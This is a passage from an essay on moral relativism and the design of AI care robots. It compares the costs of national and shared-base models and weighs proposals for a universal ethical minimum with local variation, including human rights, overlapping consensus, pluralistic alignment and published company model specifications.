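The 60-year period doesn't affect that ratio, because an update costs 40% as much as building in both designs. The total bill would grow over time, but the ratio would be the same after ten years or 200. It depends only on the number of nations that share the base, *N*, and the cost of a local layer as a fraction of a complete machine, *f*. The shared design costs 1/*N* + *f* times as much as separate machines, which here is 1/20 + 1/20, or 1/10.

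The most questionable figure is therefore *f*, which sets the cost of a local layer at only 5% of the cost of a complete machine. This is plausible if engineers can add local norms at the end, as the developers of the Swiss model Apertus did with their charter. It is too low if a nation's norms affect nearly everything a machine does, including how it interprets a frightened patient's question. The table shows what happens when local layers cost more.

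| Cost of each local layer | Separate machines | Shared base with local layers | Shared cost as a share of separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to build, 2 per update | 11,600 | 1,160 | 10% |
| 5 to build, with updates rising from 2 to 24 in steps of 2 | 11,600 | 3,800 | 33% |
| 50 to build, 20 per update | 11,600 | 6,380 | 55% |

The middle row represents nations whose values diverge, so less of the base suits everyone over time. Sharing stays cheaper until a local layer costs 95% as much as a whole machine. Cost therefore does not seem to undermine Premise 4, provided that engineers can separate a machine's norms from the rest of it.

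By the same figures, the 20 nations could save money by dropping local norms altogether, since one machine with no local layers would cost them 580 units in total. Adding the layers doubles the bill, but the extra cost is only 29 units per nation over 60 years, and a nation that cares about its norms might think it worth paying.

### What the sums leave out

The comparison omits testing. Each nation receives a first version and 12 updates, so either design has 260 releases to test. If each test costs 10 units, the total is 14,200 for separate machines and 3,760 for the shared design, which raises the shared design's relative cost from 10% to 26%. Sharing also creates extra work, because a change to the base can disrupt an unchanged local layer. A base update with a side effect like Apertus's extra refusals would reach the wards of all 20 nations.

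Before engineers can update a nation's machines, someone has to establish what the nation's norm now is. Sharing a base doesn't reduce this work. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, a study from an Islamic cultural context, shows how people in one society can agree on the main question but disagree on the next.

| Share who supported telling the patient | Healthcare providers | General public | Patients |
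|---|---|---|---|
| Her cancer diagnosis | 99.3% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| That her prognosis is poor | 6.7% | 25.3% | 36.3% |
| That treatment has failed | 94.0% | 52.7% | 61.4% |

Of the three groups, providers were the most eager to disclose a diagnosis or a failed treatment and the most reluctant to disclose a poor prognosis. A hospital that consulted only its staff when programming its robot would misjudge what patients want. It would also need to ask about each kind of news separately and repeat the questions before every update.

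Old machines are another omission. Some hospitals will put off an update because they have no time to retrain staff, or keep using robots that the manufacturer no longer supports. Suppose one robot in five misses each update and catches up at the next. When a norm reverses, the robots that miss the update will follow the old norm for five years, and a patient who moves to another ward may get the opposite response to the same question.

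Finally, money a nation will spend decades from now counts for less today. If a nation discounts future spending at 3% a year, its bill of 580 for a separate machine is worth about 309 at the start. The cost of the shared design falls in the same proportion, so discounting doesn't help a nation choose between them.

### What national models cost

The first version of Latam-GPT, the Latin American language model, had a budget of $550,000. Euronews (2026) reports that the money came mainly from the Development Bank of Latin America, but Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* gives the bank's share as $250,000 and that of CENIA, the Chilean centre that leads the project, as about $300,000. ICTworks, a blog critical of sovereign AI, reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, which is at least 180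 times Latam-GPT's budget.

Latam-GPT was cheap partly because Meta had already paid for the base model. The developers only had to continue its training on regional text. According to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*, that text included court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. The project is therefore closer to a local layer in the invented comparison than to a separate machine. The budget may also leave out unpaid work, since Levy Daniel asks how long the project can last if its contributors are volunteering their time.

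Later versions will need more money. They will run on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile, which will cost $4.5 million according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* and close to $5 million according to Euronews. That is at least eight times the budget for the first version, although other researchers will presumably use the computer too.

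It is unclear who will pay for later updates. Levy Daniel reports that CENIA has published nothing about how it will continue to fund the project, and that many regional initiatives have started strongly and then stalled for lack of money. According to Tech Policy Press, frequent changes in government priorities also disrupt science policy in Latin America. If the funding runs out, hospitals and schools that have adopted the model may keep using it, and its answers will still reflect the textbooks and court decisions of the early 2020s.

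National programmes are far more expensive. ICTworks puts Canada's strategy and Europe's joint supercomputing programme at about $2 billion each, and India's AI mission at $1.25 billion. But these figures don't measure the cost of following a nation's moral code. Canada's strategy, for example, concerns computing capacity, and Levy Daniel notes that the country isn't building a national model. ICTworks argues that such sums are far too small to compete with American companies. That seems right for the most advanced models, but country B can decide how its hospital robots break bad news without owning such a model.

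The best-known claim that national models are cheap comes from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. According to ICTworks, he told the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates that putting a nation's language and culture into its own model is "not that costly, it is also not that hard". Nvidia sells the chips that such projects need, so it gains if 20 nations each train a model instead of sharing one. His claim therefore needs checking, though Latam-GPT's first budget partly supports it. It also doesn't cover the cost of keeping the model up to date.

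Companies that sell the base have the opposite interest. Tech Policy Press points out that a rich company can adapt its existing models to Latin America for very little. Hospitals there might get a good robot that way, but they would rely on the company to keep adapting it as their norms change, even if sales are small. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) advises most countries to choose which layers to build at home and get the rest from trusted partners. Its aim is economic competitiveness, but the advice also suits a nation that cares mainly about norms, which might rent computing power and keep control of the layer that determines what the robot tells patients.

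### Whether an update can be an improvement

Suppose that after ten years of argument most people in country B come to agree with the nurse who wanted patients to get honest answers, and engineers change the robot accordingly. The nurse will say that the new version is better. She is mistaken if premise 2 of the argument for national machines is true and whatever conforms to a society's code is right there, because each version did what was right under the code of its time. Software engineers distinguish between fixing a fault and meeting a new requirement, and under premise 2 every change of moral norm is a new requirement. If people in B later returned to their old view, reversing the update would be just as good as making it was.

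Given premise 2, the cheapest way to keep B's robots right would be to stop B's moral code from changing. A government that discouraged people from questioning the code could save up to 480 of the 580 units that a separate machine costs, and its robots would never do wrong. A relativist can reply that B's code may value open debate, which would make this policy wrong in B. But that reply does not apply to a society whose code values obedience, where a government is most likely to try the policy.

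David Wong's relativism allows for better answers because he thinks any adequate morality must promote cooperation and individual flourishing. If patients who suspected the truth suffered alone and stopped trusting the staff, B's old practice may have failed by that standard, and the update would be a real improvement. Alternatively, the practice might have been acceptable when doctors could do little about cancer, and become unacceptable once patients needed the diagnosis to choose between treatments. The update would then keep B's morality adequate in new circumstances.

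Wong would have to admit that some updates are neither better nor worse. If B moved from one adequate ranking of the family's authority and the patient's wishes to another, he could call it a change but not progress. The nurse might find this disappointing, but it is more believable than the view that every update is progress or that none is. It also gives the hospital something to investigate, because the staff would have to study what happens to patients and families to find out whether an update would be an improvement. On premise 2, they would only need another survey.

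### How machines could slow moral change

Value lock-in occurs when institutions or machines make the values of one period hard to change. A machine that learned a society's norms by watching people, as *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* proposes, might seem to avoid lock-in because it could adjust as people's conduct changed. The nation would then save most of the cost of updates.

Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by Surprise?*, argues that machines of this kind are likely to reinforce the status quo. They infer values from observed behaviour, so they will probably miss the significance of an isolated act of civil disobedience or moral courage. A nurse in B who defies the rule and tells a patient the truth may be starting a reform, but the learning program will treat her act as one exception among thousands of cases in which nurses deflect.

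Delacroix also describes a problem with some learning methods, which become more certain with every observation, however surprising, so new evidence hardly affects them after a long stable period. Suppose a robot observes 1,000 conversations a year for 20 years, and staff tell the patient in 10% of them. Then the norm reverses overnight, and staff tell the patient in 97%. If the robot follows the average of everything it has observed, it will go on deflecting for another 17 years. Engineers can prevent this by giving recent observations more weight, but they then have to choose how quickly old ones lose influence. If the rate is too fast, a few unusual months could overturn a norm.

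The robot's own conduct can make matters worse. Suppose patients in B ask about a diagnosis 1,000 times a year. The robot handles 900 of these conversations and always deflects, while nurses handle the other 100 and tell the truth in 60. Nurses now tell the truth more often than not, but patients hear it in only 6% of all conversations. A program that learns from all the hospital's records will therefore still treat deflection as the norm.

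Tianyi Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that language models already create a loop of this sort. The models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. Qiu and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulations and found that the diversity of ideas in real conversations fell after new GPT models were released. This fits their hypothesis but does not establish it, because the users and their reasons for using the models may have changed at the same time. Qiu had earlier helped create ProgressGym, which uses nine centuries of text to test whether algorithms can follow changes in human values and predict further ones. Its name implies that the changes were improvements, which a relativist who holds premise 2 would have to deny.

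Delacroix worries even more about the effect on people. If machines decide what to do in moral situations, people may lose the habit of asking what is right, and their "moral muscles" may waste away. On B's wards, a young nurse who has never had to answer a patient's question about cancer may never wonder whether the rule is right. This prediction is not based on an experiment, though it is easy to believe of a busy ward.

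Other writers expect machines to aid moral change. Coeckelbergh (2022), in *The Ubuntu Robot*, argues that robots can help people reflect on their culture and change how they do things. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) suggests that designing ethical machines could speed up moral progress, because putting ethical knowledge into a machine may be easier than spreading it through millions of homes and schools. A software update could reverse the conduct of every robot in a country overnight, whereas American doctors changed their practice one at a time over many years.

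Both sides could be right, since robots might change their conduct as soon as somebody decides they should, but also make people less likely to ask whether they should. Delacroix proposes designing systems that regularly jolt their users out of moral complacency. A care robot in B could give nurses a monthly count of patients who asked for a diagnosis and did not get one. This would cost very little and give nurses who disagree with the rule some evidence.

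### Who should authorise an update

Because software can be updated quickly, it is important to settle who may order an update. In the discussion that Anderson and colleagues published, Susan Leigh Anderson expects that even well-designed machines will need updates as conditions change. She also says that people will be accountable for what driverless cars do, because people gave the cars their rules. If the same holds for care robots, a hospital should not let a learning program change the robots' norms without human approval.

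Who should approve an update depends on what it changes. If new evidence shows that bad news does not shorten patients' lives, doctors can correct the robot's estimate of harm. If a court rules that existing law already entitles patients to an answer, the hospital has to comply whatever its staff or the public think. But ranking the patient's wishes above her family's authority takes power from one group of citizens and gives it to another, so an elected legislature has the best claim to decide, after hearing from patients and from nurses who have had to carry out the old rule.

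A shared base complicates this, because its supplier can accidentally change the norms that a nation's machines follow. A firm in country A might train the base to be more forthcoming with facts, and robots in B might then start telling patients their diagnoses without anyone in B having approved it. B's hospitals need the right to refuse a new base until they have tested it with their local layer. The supplier would have to maintain old versions in the meantime, and would almost certainly charge for this.

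Someone also has to decide when a review takes place. If only people who like the present rule can start one, the nurse may wait forever. B could instead make each moral setting expire after five years unless the legislature renews it, so that those who want to keep the rule have to defend it. Reviewing and updating every ten years would be cheaper, but in the shared design it would save each nation only 24 units over 60 years, and it could leave patients under a discredited rule for up to five years longer.

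### What the cost counts against

Cost is a good objection to building separate national machines, at least where nations can share a base and still control their own norms. It is not an objection to relativism, because the price of the robots doesn't affect whether deflecting the patient's question is right in B. A relativist can accept every figure in the comparison and still ask for a layer of local norms on top of the shared base.

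A universalist also faces the cost of updates. She may believe that the truth about what to tell patients never changes, but she should expect people's understanding of it to improve, and engineers will have to revise her machine when it does.

Cost matters to a relativist with a limited budget. Premise 3 of the argument for national machines requires a machine to do what is right where it acts, but it does not require a hospital to buy one. If a hospital in B can afford either a tuned care robot or a night doctor, its managers can hire the doctor and still accept all four premises.

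## A shared minimum with local variation

A shared minimum is a small set of moral limits that every machine keeps, whatever local norms it also follows. Nations that add local norms to a shared base machine still have to decide which moral rules go into the base. If one of those rules forbids lying to patients, for example, local norms cannot override it. Proposals differ on how much the minimum should fix and who should decide the rest.

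### Human rights as the minimum

In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) propose human rights as a baseline that people across cultures recognise and that developers can build on for particular contexts. States have the main duty to protect these rights, but companies and individual engineers have duties too, so a hospital in country B could not leave their protection entirely to its government. Prabhakaran and colleagues think respect for human rights is necessary but not sufficient for an ethical machine, which leaves a good deal to local norms.

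Governments have already adopted a document along these lines. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states approved in November 2021, holds that AI should improve people's quality of life but lets individuals or groups define that for themselves, as long as their definition does not violate human rights or dignity. According to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*, all 193 members approved the non-binding text. The United States, where companies build many of the most capable models, was not a member at the time.

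Several of UNESCO's provisions apply to a care robot whose patient asks, "Do I have cancer?" Users should be able to refuse to deal with a machine and ask for a person. Humans should make the final decisions about diagnosis and treatment, and the people responsible for medical AI should consider a patient's relationships with her family and with staff. But the provisions do not specify who should hear a biopsy result first.

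Other human-rights documents give more guidance. UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics requires informed consent before treatment, so B's surgeons could not remove a tumour from a woman who thinks she has an ulcer. The declaration is less clear about what is required when she has no treatment to choose. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine entitles people to know any information collected about their health, but protects their wish not to know. If the shared minimum includes the right to know, B's robots must not keep deflecting a patient who wants an answer, except perhaps in rare cases where the news would endanger her.

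The main difficulty is therefore choosing which rights to include. According to Gabriel, rights not to be harmed have wide support but give machines little guidance about what to do, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. He also points out that human rights mainly govern how states treat people, so someone has to work out what they require of a machine. One way is to use the philosopher Henry Shue's view that human rights protect people against "standard threats", which can change over time. A talking machine that has access to a patient's records and can deceive her at any hour may be a new threat of this kind.

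UNESCO's rule on exports shows how a shared minimum can leave a conflict unresolved. Under this rule, developers from a country with ethical standards for AI should follow them when they sell to countries that may have none, while also respecting the buying country's laws, standards and practices. Suppose country A forbids robots to conceal a diagnosis, and country B has no AI standards but has a medical law that requires concealment. A firm in A can follow both A's standard and B's law only by not selling the robot, or by selling one that never handles questions about diagnoses.

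### The challenge from Asian values

Some governments have argued that human rights, at least as Western countries interpret them, do not suit their societies. The World Conference on Human Rights' *Bangkok Declaration* (1993), issued by ministers from Asian states, calls for attention to "national and regional particularities" and to different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. It also opposes making development aid conditional on human rights. But it affirms that human rights are universal and that no violation can be justified, so taken literally it is compatible with a shared minimum that each country applies in its own way.

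Others went further. At the world conference in Vienna later that year, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said individuals must put the state's rights before their own. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, argued that East Asian ideas about society and government differed fundamentally from Western ones, and that authoritarian government had helped Asian economies grow. On this view, Asian societies value order and discipline more than personal liberty, and outsiders should respect that preference.

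The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known reply in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), beginning with the claim about growth. Singapore and South Korea had grown quickly under fairly authoritarian governments, but democratic Botswana had also grown quickly, and broader statistical studies found no clear conflict between political rights and economic performance. Sen added that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because voters and journalists can force the government to act.

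He then questioned whether "Asian values" exist. About 60% of the world's people lived in Asia, and he thought no set of values distinguished them all from everyone else. He also did not think modern liberty was an ancient Western tradition. Aristotle valued freedom but excluded women and slaves from it. The Indian emperor Ashoka had inscriptions carved in the third century BC urging people to respect one another's sects. In the 1590s, while the Inquisition was active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar ordered that nobody be interfered with because of religion. Akbar's tolerance had limits, since he also wanted a young Hindu woman who had left home for a Muslim lover to be forcibly returned to her father.

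Sen's history shows that freedom is not foreign to Asia, but it is weaker evidence of what most Asians believed, because an emperor's subjects may not have agreed with his edicts. Sen also allowed that Asian societies might share some values, such as greater support for elderly parents, so his reply does not rule out a family-centred practice like B's.

Even a single tradition can support both sides on the ward. When a governor praised a man who had reported his father for stealing a sheep, Confucius answered that among his people, fathers and sons covered up for each other, and that this was integrity. A designer in B might cite this in favour of following the family's wishes. The nurse who wants patients to get honest answers could reply that Confucius also advised telling a prince the truth even if it offended him.

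Sen also argues, without relying on history, that people have human rights because they are human, not because they are citizens of a particular country, so what a government or a tradition approves cannot cancel them. The people whose rights are at stake in the debate are Asian, and Western hypocrisy does not weaken their claims. A relativist who accepts premise 2, that whatever conforms to a society's moral code is right in that society, will reject this argument's universalist starting point.

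Prabhakaran and colleagues make a more modest argument against relativism. They use the political scientist Jack Donnelly's idea of "relative universality", which treats human rights as a minimal response to values found across cultures and to the dangers that modern institutions pose to human dignity. On this account, B could need patients' rights even if earlier generations there did not, because large hospitals and computerised records have given strangers more power over the sick.

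Prabhakaran and colleagues also answer the charge of neo-imperialism. They concede that Western states have used human rights strategically, but point out that people have also used them against colonial rule and authoritarian governments. Delegates from China, Chile, Lebanon and India helped to draft the Universal Declaration of 1948, but eight countries abstained from the vote and colonies had no vote. Prabhakaran and colleagues put more weight on the covenants of 1966, which a larger group of countries shaped. This is a good defence of human rights as a starting point, though it does not show that every later addition to the list has the same support.

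### Agreement for different reasons

Gabriel looks for shared principles through what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for different religious or philosophical reasons. One person may support a right to bodily safety because she thinks human life is sacred, another because he sees the right as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and a third because it reduces suffering. They need to agree only about a particular subject, such as how machines may treat people, and can disagree about everything else.

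Such agreement may be mostly verbal. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents in which Anna Jobin and colleagues found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what these principles meant and how to apply them. For example, one person may think fairness requires only an unbiased procedure, while another thinks it also depends on who benefits. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little part in the debate. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of a consensus.

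A rule that designers in both A and B accept could easily fail to settle what a robot should do on the ward. They might agree that it must respect the patient's dignity, but in A this would mean telling her bad news, while in B it would mean keeping the news from her.

Requiring unanimity also encourages vague wording. If each of 193 countries had a 99% chance of accepting a rule and decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99 to the power of 193, or about 14%. Negotiators who need everyone's agreement therefore have a strong incentive to choose words that countries can interpret differently. Governments do not actually decide independently, but the incentive remains.

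One reply is to seek agreement on cases instead of words. The invented panels of ethicists from A and B, for example, agreed about three of their four patients, and both would inform the woman who had to choose a treatment that week. Such verdicts are specific enough to program. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for the American commission that produced the Belmont Report on research ethics, recalled that its members often agreed about particular cases while disagreeing about the reasons. But the panels disagreed about the fourth patient, who had no choice to make yet, so this approach does not settle that case.

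Gabriel also discusses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment about what people would choose if they did not know their own moral beliefs or position in society. Someone behind the veil would not know whether she would be the patient or a relative, or whether she would live in A or B, so she would take a risk by imposing either country's rule on everyone. She would probably want the hospital to ask each patient in advance. A strict defender of B's practice could object that the thought experiment favours individuals from the start, because people in it must set aside the family ties that he thinks should decide the matter.

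An overlapping consensus also has to last. Gabriel requires that people continue to endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. Suppose B accepts a ban on lying robots only because A makes all the robots. B might drop the ban as soon as it could make its own. Rawls would call this a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that holds only while it suits the parties.

### Built-in norms and learned ones

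A designer could build in far fewer norms and let the machine learn the rest. Bertram Malle, a psychologist who has worked with the roboticist Matthias Scheutz on moral competence in robots, described this approach for Robohub in 2015. An iron that switches itself off has a minimal kind of machine morality, because it prevents harm. Social robots need to prevent harm too, but they also need to learn many norms from the community they join, as children do.

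Malle describes two ways children learn norms. They notice how people usually behave and how others react when someone breaks the pattern. The severity of the reaction suggests whether the pattern is a strict rule or a convention. People also teach children directly, by showing or telling them what to do. A robot could learn in both ways, and might get a head start from films and television, with people helping it interpret what it sees.

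The IEEE guidance in *A/IS culture and context* proposes a similar plan with stronger limits. Designers identify a starting set of norms for the community and the job, within the constraints of human rights. The machine can then compare people's behaviour with what its norms predict, ask for help when it is too uncertain, and respond to instruction and criticism. The community can range in size from a nursing home to a nation. Its members should have a say in changes, perhaps through a representative panel, because the guidance warns against letting a machine adopt new norms without public or expert review.

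A robot on the ward could learn badly mistaken lessons from people's reactions. When a nurse in B tells a patient the truth, the relatives may shout at the nurse and complain to the manager. When another nurse tells a patient that her tumour is an ulcer, the patient thanks him. The robot would learn that telling the truth is a serious offence and that lying hardly matters, because the person who would object most to the lie does not know about it.

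The guidance partly remedies this by requiring designers to represent vulnerable groups as well as the dominant one. Engineers could interview former patients who later discovered that staff had deceived them. Having the robot ask for help when it is uncertain would be less effective, since it may be confident after seeing so many one-sided reactions. Designers therefore have good reason to build in norms, such as honesty, against wrongs that victims seldom notice.

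Even a minimum as simple as preventing harm can decide the patient's case, depending on what counts as harm. According to the guidance, general prohibitions on harming people typically override more specific norms against lying. If designers in B classify bad news as harm, their robot may therefore lie to the patient, whereas a robot from A will not if its designers classify deception as harm. Because designers can share a norm but disagree about what it forbids, the people who write the starting set need to define harm and publish the definition.

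### Machines that act alone only where ethicists agree

The Andersons' approach limits what a machine may do without supervision. In *The promise of ethical machines*, published in Inquirer, Susan Leigh Anderson argues that machines should act autonomously only in areas where ethicists agree about acceptable behaviour. Otherwise, she warns, people may turn against autonomous machines in general. Ethicists decide both the boundary of the agreed area, which is fixed, and the principles, which can vary with the machine's job. A rescue robot, for example, needs a way to decide which victims to look for first, while an eldercare robot needs to respect the autonomy of the person it looks after.

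If A's ethicists all favour telling the patient and B's all favour deflecting, the result of this rule depends on whose agreement it requires. If ethicists in A and B have to agree with one another, the robot in each country must fetch a person instead of answering the patient itself. If agreement within each country is enough, each robot may act alone, and the two will do opposite things. Anderson's worry about a backlash fits the second reading, since the public in B is unlikely to protest when a robot does what everyone in B expects. But her belief that some practices are wrong even where a society approves of them fits the first reading better.

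Ethicists can also agree and be wrong, as most American doctors were in 1961 when they favoured concealing cancer from patients. Anderson can reply that medical custom differs from ethical argument, and that ethicists should revise the area as their understanding improves. Her rule at least keeps machines out of disputes that ethicists already recognise.

Handing a question to a person can reveal the answer. If a hospital robot calls a nurse only when a patient with a bad result asks about cancer, patients will soon learn what the call means. So the robot has to call a nurse for every patient who asks, whatever their result. Staff may find this a burden at night, when a hospital most wants the robot's help.

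In 2013, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody could choose a moral code for machines that would satisfy everyone, because people do not share one ethics. He thought researchers should stop trying to build machines that make moral decisions and concentrate on making machines safe and law-abiding.

Yampolskiy is right that a designer cannot satisfy everyone, but neither can hospital managers, and patients still need care. His alternative also involves moral disagreement, because engineers must decide whether bad news is a harm before they can call a robot safe, and a law-abiding robot will follow whatever B's legislature has decided about disclosure. He could answer that a hospital should not let a machine talk to patients about their health at all. That would avoid the problem on the ward, but the reason for such a ban applies only to questions like whether to disclose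 bad news. It is not a reason to reject a robot that decides when to remind a patient about an antibiotic.

### Several views in one machine

Researchers working on pluralistic alignment try to make a single system reflect people's disagreements. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three ways of doing this. A model can present the range of reasonable answers to a question, follow a particular view that someone has chosen for it, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population does.

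Presenting several answers works well for a student who asks whether patients should always hear their diagnosis, but it would be a strange way to treat the patient, who has asked whether she has cancer. A robot that told her what people in A and B think about disclosure would be avoiding her question, and she might well guess that the diagnosis is bad. Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include, so this form of pluralism needs its own minimum standard.

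Matching a population's answers is useful for predicting the outcome of a survey or public meeting, but in the hospitals of a divided country like D, it would leave which answer each patient gets to chance.

Following a chosen view is more promising, provided that the right person chooses. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguish guidance that a user has consented to from goals that experts impose on her. They want communities to be able to customise AI systems, and many legitimate bodies to oversee those systems instead of one. They reject both paternalism and a "naïve moral relativism" in which a machine satisfies preferences whether or not they are appropriate. They would keep safety fixed while users and communities control the aims a system pursues.

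But users and communities may want different things, and B's hospital has to know whose choice counts when a patient and her relatives disagree. Laukkonen and colleagues see this conflict as a reason to have many centres of oversight, which helps people who can go elsewhere but not a patient confined to bed. Because the robot can present several views, the hospital could reduce the problem by having it explain at admission, before any test, that some patients want to hear all their results, others want a relative to hear them first, and others want to decide later. The robot could then follow the patient's choice, though this still ranks her wishes above her family's.

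### What AI companies allow to vary

Companies that sell one model in many countries already have to decide what may vary between them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's published Model Spec its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains how the framework applies to local versions, which the company wants to reflect local laws, cultural norms and values as well as languages. The pilot it describes is much narrower, and adapts ChatGPT to Estonian school curricula and teaching methods.

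Some limits apply everywhere. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or let people use them for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. For products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, it also commits that localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it has to tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information.

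That last commitment would be awkward in B. Suppose B's law forbids software to disclose a cancer diagnosis before the family has agreed. If ChatGPT notified a patient that the law required it to omit a diagnosis, the patient could infer nearly everything. The company could avoid this by showing the same notice to everyone who asks about test results, including healthy patients. A hospital that built its own robot on an OpenAI model would not be offering a product like ChatGPT, so the consumer commitments might not cover the robot. The limits on all uses would still apply, but A and B disagree about whether concealing a diagnosis undermines a patient's autonomy.

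The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 also combines fixed limits with room for variation. No customer can change its short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons. Beyond these, Anthropic asks Claude to act in ways that people with many different values could reasonably accept, and to be wary of reducing the world's diversity. Honesty is not a hard constraint, but Anthropic treats it as close to one and rules out even white lies. Claude may still withhold information, for example when a business has a legitimate reason to restrict what it discusses, but it should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look for help elsewhere.

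A care robot that followed these rules could decline to discuss test results and offer to call a doctor, but it could not tell the patient that she was well. This would suit hospitals in B that only want to delay bad news, but not those that rely on a reassuring lie.

Both companies publish their rules, so people in B can at least read and criticise the limits. But company staff set those limits, and patients in B cannot vote the staff out. The companies could reply that governments and hospitals can buy from someone else. That reply is fair if B has several good suppliers, but weak if they all have similar rules or B depends on a single supplier.

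### The same patient under each proposal

The proposals differ most clearly when the patient's circumstances change. In the table, the patient is in country B and asks "Do I have cancer?" after her family has asked the staff not to tell her. The answers depend on the definitions and verdicts already described.

| Proposal | She has no treatment to choose yet | She must consent to surgery tomorrow |
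|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Deflects, unless the minimum includes a right to know her own health information | Ensures that a doctor tells her before she consents |
| Overlapping consensus | Follows B's norm and deflects, because A and B disagree | Tells her with a doctor present |
| Built-in and learned norms | Deflects, but without lying if honesty is built in | Probably deflects, unless a built-in norm requires informed consent |
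| Action only where ethicists of both countries agree | Hands the question to a person | Ensures that a doctor tells her |
| Pluralistic alignment, following her own choice | Does what she asked for at admission | Does what she asked for, if she may delegate consent |

Most of the proposals protect the patient when she has to consent to surgery. The learning robot might not, because it may have seen staff in B conceal diagnoses even from patients about to have operations. When she has no treatment to choose, only her own choice at admission or a right to know guarantees her an answer.

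A limit on machines does not bind the people they call in. An honest robot in B may fetch a doctor, who then falsely tells the patient she has an ulcer. The robot has kept to the minimum, but the patient is still misinformed. Human rights have an advantage because they apply to doctors and hospitals as well as to software.

### Whether a minimum assumes universalism

Some of these proposals openly assume universalism. Sen holds that people have rights simply because they are human. Gabriel's search for fair principles starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, which a society with a strict caste system would reject.

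People can also arrive at the same limits without universalism. An appraiser relativist could refuse to sell surveillance software anywhere because her own society's code condemns it. States could adopt a limit as a bargain, which on Gilbert Harman's theory might morally bind those who joined it. Researchers might also find a rule that every existing moral code contains.

These foundations lead to different results when a society's moral views change. Suppose ten nations agree that no robot may help to keep people enslaved, and most people in one of them later come to approve of slavery. If the limit was only what all ten codes had in common, it no longer exists. If it was a bargain, the other nine can object if the tenth nation breaks it, but they may have no grounds to object if it withdraws under the agreed terms. An appraiser relativist can still condemn slavery by her own code and refuse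 to supply the robots. A universalist can also say that the tenth nation is wronging the people it enslaves, whatever its code now permits.

Premise 2 rules out any minimum that overrides a society's code, because it makes the code the final authority on what is right in that society. David Wong's relativism allows such a minimum, but it does so by setting universal limits that every adequate morality has to respect.

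A firm in A could reach a ban on lying for its care robot by any of these routes, and patients in B would notice no difference at first. The route would matter when B's government asked the firm to remove the ban. If the firm had adopted the ban only because every country agreed on it, the firm would no longer have a reason to refuse.
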